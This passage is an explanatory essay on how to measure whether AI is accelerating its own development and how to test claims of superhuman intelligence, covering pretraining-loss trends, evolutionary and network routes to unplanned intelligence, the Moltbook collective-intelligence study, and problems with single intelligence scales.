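In November, OpenAI released a different kind of measurement, the loss (or log-perplexity) of its language models on its own code. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it hasn't seen. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that after the first stage of training, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major mathematical results. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens (e^0.99), and the third model among 2.1.

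In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated from OpenAI's data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would predict a slowdown. But loss hardly moved in the earlier period. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* observes that GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, because OpenAI's gains in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training. Loss doesn't measure those gains, so its sevenfold acceleration doesn't mean that overall progress became seven times faster.

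A smaller drop in loss can be a bigger achievement if it comes later, because some of the uncertainty in any text is impossible to remove, though nobody knows how much. If the lowest possible loss were 0.6, going from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of the avoidable error, while going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third. The change may also be partly an artefact, since OpenAI changed how it divided text into tokens and tested the models on a fairly small sample.

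The loss figures don't show why progress sped up. OpenAI attributed the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, though AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

### How these findings can all be true

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI measured different things and may be at different stages, so their findings needn't conflict.

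Much of the extra output may add little to progress. Employees can feel 12 times as productive while their company improves its models only twice as fast, because reviews, experiments and decisions still take time. Benchmark results also may not carry over to messier work. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark-based forecasts imply.

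Computing power and human discoveries also affect the trend. After interviewing the researchers involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview to human research. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that more computing power for training was another likely cause. Even METR's confidence about Anthropic applies only to computing power for training, and experiments also use a great deal.

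Changes in training methods can have a similar effect. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up on several measures around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. But an index based on WeirdML, a coding benchmark, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent training may not have focused on tasks like WeirdML's, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools.

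An industry's growth can accelerate even when no single company's does. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) gives the example of revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, overall growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Similarly, a chart of the best model from any company could bend upwards when a company whose models are improving faster takes the lead.

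AI can also contribute a great deal without changing the trend. If research gets harder every year, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace. This may explain why Google DeepMind reported a steady rate in October, while its chief credited AI with recent gains in November. He gave no measurement to support his claim.

Finally, AI can carry out one part of its own development without people while the whole process still depends on them. An agent may write a faster program, test it and build on the result without help, as Weco's did. Building a new model also requires people to choose research directions, decide which results to trust and buy hardware. Claude could lead 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, or even 90%, and the slowest remaining tasks would still limit how fast the whole company progresses.

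### What outsiders would need to see

Governments can't learn much from public models about whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR's estimate of the acceleration rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when it included Anthropic's newest models, which were unreleased at the time. A regulator would therefore need results from internal models and the dates their training finished. It would also need records of computing, staff and spending on AI agents over the same period, to compare explanations for the acceleration. This data is sensitive, but an inspector could examine it in confidence, as METR did, and publish the conclusions.

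The baseline must also stay fixed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that a continuous acceleration could go unnoticed if the trend used for comparison also keeps getting steeper. For example, if the pace rises by 20% a year, each year looks only slightly faster than the last, but the pace more than doubles in four years.

Comparisons between companies are harder. Anthropic has proposed that other laboratories publish figures like its own, while OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants the industry to report loss and agree on limits based on it. But companies use different training data and test texts, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief objected that their scores aren't directly comparable. A regulator could partly solve this by testing every company's models on the same secret text. That test would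 still miss any gains from later training, so the regulator would need benchmark results too.

### Telling a self-sustaining loop from an ordinary gain

Suppose a company needs 12 months to make a certain amount of progress. Better tools cut this to six months, and every later step of the same size also takes six. That is an ordinary productivity gain. In a self-sustaining loop, the steps might take 12, six, four and then three months, because each new model speeds up the work on the next, even if the company adds no staff or chips. People may still take part, as long as the loop doesn't need more and more of them. After the first two steps the two cases look identical, so a single doubling of the pace can't distinguish them. A judge could proceed as follows:

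1. Choose a measure of progress and a fixed baseline period.
2. Estimate how much of any acceleration came from extra computing, extra staff or one-off human discoveries, and subtract it.
3. Give similar teams an older and a newer model, with the same computing budget, and compare how much progress they make on the same kind of research.
4. Check whether the improvement from one model to the next is large enough to offset the growing difficulty of research.
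5. See whether the pace keeps rising when staff and computing stop growing.

Anthropic does fairly well on the first two steps. METR used a fixed baseline, though possibly an unusually slow one. With other causes subtracted, its estimates imply that AI made development about 1.7 times as fast.

There is almost no public evidence on the third step. The closest thing to a comparison of successive models is the staff polls, in which self-reported productivity doubled after Claude Mythos 5, but METR gave those polls very little weight. On the fourth step, the growth model of Cunningham and colleagues puts present gains below the necessary level under one estimate of how fast software is improving, and above it under another. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this.

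Nobody has carried out the fifth step, because Anthropic has kept adding computing. The evidence therefore supports a large speed-up from AI but doesn't establish a self-sustaining loop. Establishing one would require the pace to keep rising through several more models while Anthropic's staff and computing stayed roughly constant. Anthropic's own safety policy has a less demanding test, which is met if progress has doubled and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has probably already met it.

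## Superhuman intelligence that nobody set out to build

On the routes so far, somebody is trying to build or improve a mind. Superhuman intelligence might also arise unintentionally. A blind search could stumble on it, as evolution did with human intelligence. A network of computers and people could become more capable than any of its parts. Or a trained model could turn out to have an ability its developers never planned. Of these three, only unplanned abilities in trained models are already common, and they appear in systems that companies are trying to make more capable.

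### Rerunning evolution

Evolution produced human intelligence without a plan, so a computer simulation of evolution might also produce intelligence. Programs would vary at random, and the more successful ones would leave more copies. Someone would have to start the simulation, but after enough generations it might produce intelligent programs that nobody designed.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of this argument. In the first, evolution produced intelligence without foresight, so intelligence can't be extremely hard to create, and engineers will probably manage it by some method. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people achieved it. In the second, engineers would run evolution on sufficiently fast computers. Both versions assume that evolution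 didn't need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence.

Human existence is poor evidence for that assumption. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets that have life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, any intelligent beings that evolve will look back and find that evolution produced them. Similarly, a reporter who interviews only lottery winners can't work out the odds of winning from the fact that they all won.

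Shulman and Bostrom try to defend the argument with evidence that this selection effect can't explain. Observers are bound to find that intelligence evolved once on their planet, but not that anything similar evolved several times. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses evolved large brains and good memories, and they use tools. Crows and elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago, also became clever. Getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal therefore probably doesn't take extraordinary luck.

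This doesn't settle how likely the earlier and later steps were. All these animals inherited their nervous systems from the same ancestor, so the first nervous system could have been a fluke. That ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible. No other living species has reached the human level of intelligence. That step might be very unlikely, or the first species to take it might usually prevent others from following.

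The timing of human evolution provides a further clue. Suppose intelligence requires n steps in sequence, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than the Earth's whole habitable lifetime. The chance of completing them all within a time t is then roughly proportional to tⁿ. Humans appeared after about 4.4 billion of the Earth's estimated 5.5 billion habitable years, or 80% of the time available. Of all the planets where intelligence evolves in time, the share where it appears this early is

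0.8ⁿ

This comes to 80% for one step, 21% for seven and about 1% for twenty. Human evolution therefore probably didn't depend on dozens of lucky steps, but it could have depended on a few. The calculation also can't show how unlikely each step was. On the rare planets where every step happens, a step that normally takes a trillion years takes about as long as one that normally takes ten billion, because all the steps have to fit into the same period.

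The weight this evidence deserves depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which is unsettled. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample of all the observers who exist, and then the evidence from octopuses and timing matters. Under the self-indication assumption, people should also favour theories on which more observers exist. There would be vastly more observers if intelligence evolved easily, so this assumption almost settles whether it does, even without the evidence from octopuses. Some philosophers distrust the assumption for that reason. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but doesn't defeat it.

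Even if evolution wasn't especially lucky, it had enormous resources. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to match them. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, roughly 10⁵, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons, and all other animals might raise the total to 10²⁵. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second. Nervous systems have existed for somewhat less than a billion years, so to repeat their evolution within a year, a computer would have to run a billion times faster than nature:

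10²⁵ neurons × 10³ operations per second × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations per second

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the neuron model is. The fastest supercomputer at the time reached 10¹⁶. El Capitan is more than a hundred times faster, but even the lowest estimate is several trillion times its speed.

Engineers could take shortcuts, such as rewarding intelligence directly. Much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as resistance to parasites, and it often favoured short-lived animals that gained little from intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom thought such shortcuts might reduce the computing requirement by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude. From a starting point of 10³⁷, a reduction of 25 orders would let a laptop run the search, but a reduction of 5 would leave it infeasible. The simulated creatures would also need an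 environment, and simulating a physically realistic one could take more computation than simulating their brains.

Artificial-life experiments have produced ingenious behaviour on a much smaller scale. In Tierra, a virtual world that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Parasites soon evolved that used other programs' copying instructions, followed by hosts that could resist them. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues used a similar system, Avida, to see whether programs could evolve a fairly complex logical operation. Programs in 23 of 50 populations did so when the researchers also rewarded simpler operations, but none did when they rewarded only the complex one. Blind search can therefore build complicated abilities if useful intermediate steps exist. Nobody knows whether such steps lead all the way to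 general intelligence in an artificial world, and no experiment of this kind has produced anything as versatile as a crow.

Machine learning is a far more efficient search than evolution. The training procedure calculates which way to adjust each number in a network, whereas natural selection depends on little more than how many offspring each animal leaves. If a search does find superhuman intelligence, it will probably be machine learning, run by people who are looking for something of the kind.

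### Networks that might "wake up"

A network might become intelligent without any such search. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) suggested that large computer networks and their users might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity. He thought the internet was developing so fast that it might produce superhuman intelligence before AI or biology did. His example was Usenet, an early discussion system whose members helped system administrators solve problems that might otherwise have overwhelmed them. Usenet shows that a network can help people pool their knowledge, but Vinge didn't explain what would turn a network and its users into a single intelligence.

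In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen (2012) uses "global brain" for the network of all people, computers and stores of knowledge, which solves problems and learns without anyone in control. He traces the idea to three traditions older than the internet. The sociologist Herbert Spencer compared society to a living organism. H. G. Wells imagined a "world brain", a constantly updated encyclopedia open to everyone. The priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin expected human minds to merge into a higher consciousness. Heylighen thought Wikipedia was approaching Wells's vision but was still far from an active, autonomous brain.

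Some supporters of the idea expect a sudden change. The complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress argued that a system can reach a new level of organisation once it has enough parts that communicate quickly enough. He compared the world's nearly 10 billion people with the brain's neurons, which he also put at 10 billion. But the brain has about 86 billion neurons, and their number matters less than how they connect. An elephant's brain, for example, has about three times as many as a person's.

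Schneider (2026), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, gives the idea a more precise form. Her Global Brain Argument has four premises:

1. AI becomes "hyperintelligent". This means that it is either superintelligent or a savant, far ahead of people in some respects but seriously deficient in others.
2. One or more of these systems is a global brain, with an integrated worldwide presence on the internet that includes or works with the leading apps and search engines. It is also a complex adaptive system, which means that, like an economy, it consists of many parts that adjust to one another without complete central control.
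3. People connect to this system as nodes that both send and receive information.
4. If the first three premises hold, these people are part of a global brain.

It follows that connected people become part of a global brain. Schneider doesn't claim that this brain would be conscious or that it would include the whole internet.

She thinks the first premise is already true. Chatbots can draw on much of the internet and write ten pages in seconds, but they also invent facts. This reasonably describes a savant, but it sets a low standard for "hyperintelligent" because it doesn't require any single system to be better than people overall.

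Schneider also accepts the third premise, because social media already puts people in a feedback loop. An app learns from what its users watch, and what it shows them next changes what they think and do. But the premise requires people to be nodes in a global brain, and the feedback loop shows only that they are nodes in some system. Whether that system is a global brain depends on the second premise.

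The second premise is the hardest to assess. Schneider leaves open whether a global brain exists now, and expects one within five to ten years if current trends continue. She is uncertain partly because governments may run secret systems with unknown abilities. That is possible, but it makes the claim very hard to disprove, because a failed search could be explained by secrecy. Her definition also covers systems that a single organisation controls, so a company that connected its email, maps, search engine and AI models closely enough might own a global brain, much of which it would have built on purpose.

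Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion only describes what people belong to, not what the whole can do. The world economy is a complex adaptive system with billions of members, but it can't take a test. To show that a global brain was superhuman, someone would have to choose a task and compare the brain's performance on it with that of the best humans. Schneider points out that these networks share apps, data and users, so even experts might be unable to tell where one ends and the next begins, and a tester wouldn't know which system had produced an answer.

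### A patchwork of specialists

A newer proposal is easier to test because it concerns AI agents that do identifiable jobs. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform any task people can routinely perform. They suggest that the first AGI may be a "patchwork AGI" formed from many agents that have different skills and can call on one another, rather than a single system.

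Their example is a financial report that none of the agents involved could have produced alone. One agent takes the job and has a second find news and company filings. A third extracts the revenue and profit figures, a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and the first combines the results.

In this example the first agent organises the others, so the result is ordinary teamwork. It would become emergence if the same thing happened across thousands of firms. The agent that reads company filings might also sell its services to a law firm's agent, which might work for a hospital's agent. Each owner would be trying to get one job done cheaply, and nobody would have planned the full range of tasks the network could handle.

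Tomašev and colleagues think economic incentives make this outcome more likely. A top model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper specialist model that is good enough. Common technical standards, such as the Model Context Protocol, make it easier for agents to use tools and work together. If connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and general ability will emerge late or not at all. If it becomes almost free, the network could grow very quickly. General ability might also emerge suddenly if somebody introduced a much better program for dividing up tasks.

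Single models also keep gaining new skills, so the network can be the first AGI only if it forms before one model can do everything the specialists can. After that, the network might still be cheaper, but a single model would match its range of abilities.

A patchwork AGI wouldn't necessarily be superhuman either, because the definition requires only that it can do what people routinely do. It might surpass them by working faster or by combining more kinds of expertise than any human team. Tomašev and colleagues would also use the term, in a weaker sense, for a system that included people, if the agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow or physical tasks. Anyone judging whether such a system was superhuman would have to work out how much of the result came from those people.

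### Two million agents on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents, each with a language model and a memory, repeatedly browse, post, comment and vote. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the network's more than two million agents were collectively intelligent. Li and colleagues added "probing agents" that looked like ordinary members, posted tasks with known answers and left the other agents to respond.

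The tasks had three levels of difficulty. The hardest tested whether agents could reason together, using questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult problems in many subjects. The middle level tested whether they could combine information from several comments, and the easiest tested whether they could respond to one another at all.

| Task | Posts | Posts with replies | Result |
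|---|---|---|---|
| Very difficult exam questions | 2,158 | 35 | 3 discussions reached the right answer |
| School arithmetic with the facts spread over several comments | 103 | 10 | 11 of 17 replies had the right answer |
| Counting | 50 | 15 | 6 of 17 replies gave the right next number |

GPT-5.2 working alone got 7.0% of the exam questions right, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 15.7%. The Moltbook discussions reached the right answer on 0.14%, mostly because more than 98% of the posts received no reply.

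A fairer comparison uses only the 35 questions that received replies. The discussions reached the right answer on three of them, and at least one comment contained it on four, so discussion did not improve on the best individual comments. The two models working alone got five and seven right. With so few questions, these differences could easily be due to chance.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the discussions contained useful hints. They removed comments that stated an answer and showed the rest to nine models. Three models did better with the comments, one did the same and five did worse. Chance may explain much of this too. GPT-5.2 got two more questions right with the comments, but its score without them also differed by two questions between two parts of the study. More than three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant, and many just praised the question or expressed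 interest.

The arithmetic task shows more clearly what went wrong. The agents could combine information from several sources but rarely did. One post asked for a basketball player's total score over four years, and separate comments said that she played 40 games a year and scored 21 points a game. Any agent that read them all could work out 4 × 40 × 21 = 3,360. About 90% of these posts got no reply from ordinary agents, but 11 of the 12 replies that attempted an answer were right.

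In the counting task, a post gave a number and a rule, such as counting in twos, and the next agent only had to continue the sequence. Seventy per cent of these posts got no reply, and most of the replies were off-topic or spam. Data from the rest of Moltbook showed the same pattern. Popular posts attracted more replies, but these seldom led to a conversation.

Sharing a website did not make the two million agents collectively intelligent. Li and colleagues conclude that this was mainly because the agents interacted rarely and superficially, not because they lacked individual ability. The arithmetic results support this conclusion. The counting results suggest that many agents also paid little attention to what they were answering.

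The study is good evidence against the idea that large numbers of agents are enough, but it doesn't show what the same agents could do with better organisation or a reason to help. On Moltbook no agent had to read or answer anything. The study didn't test designed teams, in which software assigns the roles and passes each agent's work to the next. Li and colleagues mention several designed systems with impressive results, including ChatDev, in which agents take on different jobs in software development. The study also didn't test the kind of market that Tomašev and colleagues describe, where an agent that ignored a request would lose a sale.

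### Unforeseen abilities in trained models

A single model can also surprise its makers, since they don't design each of its abilities. Schneider cites GPT-4, which scored higher than about 90% of candidates on the American law school entrance exam, although earlier models in the series could barely write coherent text. She also describes an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek in a virtual world and began to stockpile objects to gain an advantage.

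In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. On certain tasks, small models did no better than guessing, while models above a certain size did much better. Researchers called these abilities "emergent" and worried that the next, larger model might have dangerous abilities that nobody could predict from the current one.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting credit is p¹⁰. That chance is 0.1% when accuracy per digit is 50%, 11% at 80%, about 60% at 95% and about 90% at 99%. So even if accuracy per digit improves steadily as models get larger, the score stays near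 zero and then rises sharply. If the test gave credit for each correct digit, the jump would disappear.

This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter. An accountant can't use a total with one wrong digit, so a model may become useful quite suddenly even if it has improved gradually. Researchers could anticipate such a change by measuring accuracy on each step, but only for abilities they had thought to test.

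Nobody has settled whether all sudden jumps are caused by how models are scored. Schneider argues that the answer matters little for safety, because either way developers fail to predict what the next model will do. Steady trends can also change, as METR found when it compared the recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss with the fall in earlier years.

Of the three kinds of accident, this is the most likely to produce a superhuman ability soon. It is also the least accidental, because the company intends to build a more capable model but doesn't know in advance what the model will be good at. The ability could therefore exist for some time before anybody thinks to test for it.

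### What tests of single agents miss

A group is collectively intelligent if it does better than its best member would alone. Li and colleagues write this as

g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ

Here fᵢ is what member i achieves alone, and g is what the group achieves when its members interact in the way I.

Suppose three advisers answer yes-or-no questions by majority vote. If each is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time, so the group passes the test. Now suppose one adviser is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%. The average is still 70%, but the majority is right only 79% of the time, so the group would do better to follow its best member. Copies of one AI model tend to make the same mistakes, so they gain less from voting than independent advisers would.

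A fair test also has to give the best member as much time and computing power as the whole group. Otherwise a team of a hundred agents might win only because it had a hundred times the resources. A group that passes isn't necessarily superhuman. A group of three advisers that is right 78% of the time may do worse than a good human specialist, so the judge also has to compare the group with the best humans.

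Testing each agent separately can't replace testing the group together. *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how a group's performance could change while its members stay the same. In the model, agents meet in pairs and choose whether to go ahead or give way, like two programmers who want to edit the same file. If both go ahead, each loses one point. If both give way, each gains three. If only one goes ahead, that agent gains six points and the other gains two, for an average of four. Agents with no way to coordinate end up choosing at random and average 2.5 points.

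They can do better if they develop stable roles. Each agent builds up a reputation from its past choices, and its partners see a blurred version of that reputation. When an agent that usually goes ahead meets one that usually gives way, both can tell what to do, and acting accordingly strengthens their reputations. Whether these roles last depends on the "loop gain", which is the product of four factors:

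loop gain = persistence of reputations × agents' skill at reading them × clarity of the signal × strength of the conventions

If the loop gain is below one, any roles that form fade away. Above one, they sustain themselves.

Suppose the loop gain is 0.8 and the company that runs the platform halves the noise in the signal. This doubles the clarity, so the gain rises to 1.6. Roles form, and the average payoff starts to rise from 2.5 towards 4. No agent has changed, so testing each agent alone would give the same result as before. The company could get a similar effect by pairing agents more cleverly.

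Tests of single agents would still be useful in this model, because agents that are too bad at reading signals can't sustain roles on any platform. The tests could show that a group is unable to coordinate, but not that a capable group hasn't started coordinating yet.

The company might be able to detect the change before it happens. As the loop gain approaches one, the variance of the agents' reputations grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − gain), reaching twice its starting value at a gain of 0.5 and ten times at 0.9. Only the platform holds the data needed to measure this, and if the gain rises too quickly, there may be no time to act on the warning. Tomašev and colleagues suggest two other signs: groups of agents that complete harder tasks than any member could, and stable clusters that exchange a lot of information.

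Puelma Touzel's result is theoretical, and playing this game well is a long way from solving scientific problems. The result shows that the blind spot can exist, but it doesn't show that any real network is close to a threshold. Moltbook suggests how the blind spot might matter in practice. Most of the agents that attempted the arithmetic got it right, and the group failed because so few tried. If the site began to reward useful replies, the group might quickly improve a great deal with the same models. A judge would therefore have to test the group as a whole, and retest it whenever its operator changed how the agents find, pay or talk to one another.

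## Stating the claim: better than whom, and at what

A claim that a system is superhuman is testable only if it specifies a task and the people the system has to beat. These choices often determine whether the system counts as superhuman, and they matter equally for a copied brain, an enhanced person, an AI model and a network of agents.

### Fixing the terms

The claim that a system is "better than doctors at medicine" is too vague to test. Reading a scan, choosing a treatment and explaining it to a patient are separate tasks, and a system may beat doctors at only one of them. Even a claim about a narrow task needs to specify which cases it covers, since a system that does well on clear scans from one hospital may do badly on blurred ones from another. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend testing each ability with several tasks in different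 formats, using questions the system can't have seen.

One proposal would compare AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, while *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult. Both are reasonable standards for human-level AI but far too low for superhuman AI. Suppose a system beats everyone in a random sample of 1,000 adults. At the 95% confidence level, up to 0.3% of all adults might still beat it, or 150,000 people in a country with 50 million adults. To show that a system is better than the best humans, a judge has to find those humans and persuade them to take the test.

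General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* shows how much a comparison between AI and humans can depend on which people are chosen. In 2026 the group used published results, mostly from technical and scientific benchmarks, to place people and AI models on one scale.

| Group | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 |
| Educated people from other fields | 1.54 |
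| Experts in the field | 2.54 |
| Committees of experts | 2.97 |
| Top performers | 4.53 |

GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scored 2.81. It was better than experts in the field, slightly worse than committees of experts and much worse than top performers, so it wasn't superhuman at these tasks. Newer models are stronger, and if scores keep rising along the same straight line, the best model would match the top performers in about October 2027.

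That forecast is shaky, because very few people set the standard. On one set of hard mathematics problems, a single computer science student represented educated people from other fields and scored 40%. The top performer, a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scored 90%. Even two groups of PhD-level experts scored differently on the same science test, at 70% and 81%, so whether a model that scored 75% is better than experts depends on the group.

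Time, tools and money also affect the result. About 40 strong mathematics students and specialists worked in teams on FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, for four and a half hours with internet access. Together they solved 35%. A system that solved 30% might have beaten each team but still lost to all of them combined. The teams would presumably have done better with a month. In METR's speedrun tests, AI did better than people on small budgets but worse on large ones.

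Burnell and colleagues want people and AI to have the same tools. But an employer's best alternative to an AI system may be a person who uses one. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers usually compare an AI working alone with a person working alone. A system could beat the person and still do worse than the two working together.

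A testable claim might therefore read: "With web search, at a cost of $5 a case, the system diagnosed these 500 skin lesions more accurately than any of the country's 20 best dermatologists, who had the same photographs and ten minutes a case." Many published results include no comparison with people. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of AI benchmarks, found a human baseline in 146 papers and none in 305. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, developers should report how many people took part, how they were recruited, their qualifications and the resources they could use.

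### One formula for every task

A claim about one task leaves open whether a system is more intelligent overall. Legg and Hutter's measure was an attempt to settle that question. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives it as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ

Here π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses its next action based on what has happened so far. An environment μ is a task together with the world where it takes place, such as chess against a particular opponent. The sum covers every environment a computer could in principle run. After each action the environment sends back an observation and a reward, and the rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect.

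K(μ) measures the environment's complexity as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of about a thousandth and a 20-bit one about a millionth. Some weighting is necessary because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favoured simple ones because they considered it intelligent to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, most people say that 10 comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to simplicity.

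The formula gives higher scores to systems that do well in many environments. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would earn a high reward in one fairly complex environment with a tiny weight, and very little elsewhere, so it would score lower than a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward and usually repeats the best one.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but that under this weighting the simpler ones almost completely determine an agent's score. A hospital would take far more than 100 bits to describe, so a system could become superhuman at running hospitals with hardly any effect on its score.

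The score cannot be computed exactly because it depends on K, which is uncomputable. Proving that a program is the shortest one that gives a certain output requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) proposed a practical substitute. Genewein and colleagues use the measure only as a guiding idea, which lets them treat intelligence as a continuum without fixing exact thresholds.

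A deeper problem is that the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. A task that takes one command on one machine may take pages of code on another. Switching machines can add only a limited number of bits, because a fixed-length translator can convert any program. But 100 extra bits divide an environment's weight by 2¹⁰⁰.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that any strategy a computer can follow will score as close to the maximum as one likes on a suitably chosen reference machine. For example, the shortest program on some machine might describe a world where an agent receives the full reward if it begins by doing nothing, and none otherwise. If this world had 99.9% of the total weight, an agent that always did nothing would score at least 0.999, while an agent that began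 by acting would score at most 0.001, however clever it was.

Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but they know of no principled way to choose a natural one. One could require a short translation program between the chosen machine and a standard one, but then somebody would have to choose the standard. The formula therefore can't rank two agents until somebody chooses a machine, and a different choice could reverse the ranking.

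### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that any single scale will have this kind of problem. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a vast number of possible goals and environments, and there is no neutral way to list or weight them.

Suppose system A scores 90 in medicine and 40 in navigation, while system B scores 60 in both. If the two subjects count equally, A wins by 65 to 60. If navigation counts for 70%, B wins by 60 to 55. Basing the weights on human abilities wouldn't be neutral either, because it would favour whatever people happen to be good at. People learn languages easily, for example, but are slow at arithmetic and can keep little in mind at once.

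Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that, like Schneider's savants, is far above people at some tasks and far below them at others. Even within one subject, it may combine superhuman insight with mistakes that hardly any person would make. Image-recognition programs already behave like this. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet the program gives it an absurd label. A 2019 study found that these programs were responding consistently to patterns in the data that people can't see. Optical illusions fool people too, but we don't take that as proof that humans lack intelligence.

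A system that scores highly on an IQ test may lack broad ability, and one with great ability can still make a ridiculous mistake. The mistake does count against any claim about the task where it occurred. If a system reads scans better than any radiologist on average but misses one obvious tumour in every thousand, a hospital needs to know both facts.

### The evidence for a common factor

This argument is much weaker if systems that are good at one task tend to be good at most others. A single number can then summarise their abilities with little loss, and most sets of weights will rank them in much the same order.

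Abilities do go together in people. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that a single common factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores across different mental tests. It also predicts how well they do at school and at work. The pattern in AI models looks even stronger:

| Source | What it compared | Share of variation due to one factor |
|---|---|---|
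| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |

This is partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the figure fell from 90% to 77%, still higher than in people. Another partial explanation, suggested by Ilić and Gignac in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), is that AI benchmarks resemble one another more than the tests in a broad IQ battery do. But Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories, where 1 means both rank the models in the same order.

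The common factor may also be weakening. Krakauer found that, across four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among the reasoning models that followed. The second figure comes from four models, so it is only weak evidence of a decline.

A factor that ranks models against each other, or people against each other, may not work for ranking models against people. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab ran into this problem. To get the sensible order in its table, it had left out eight benchmarks, mostly common-sense tests and puzzles that are easy for people but have been hard for AI. When those were included, average people ranked above experts. This was partly due to missing data, since experts had rarely taken the easy tests. When the group filled the gaps with estimates, most of the experts moved back above average people, who still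 ranked higher than they should. The evidence for a single scale is therefore good within each group but weak for comparing models with people.

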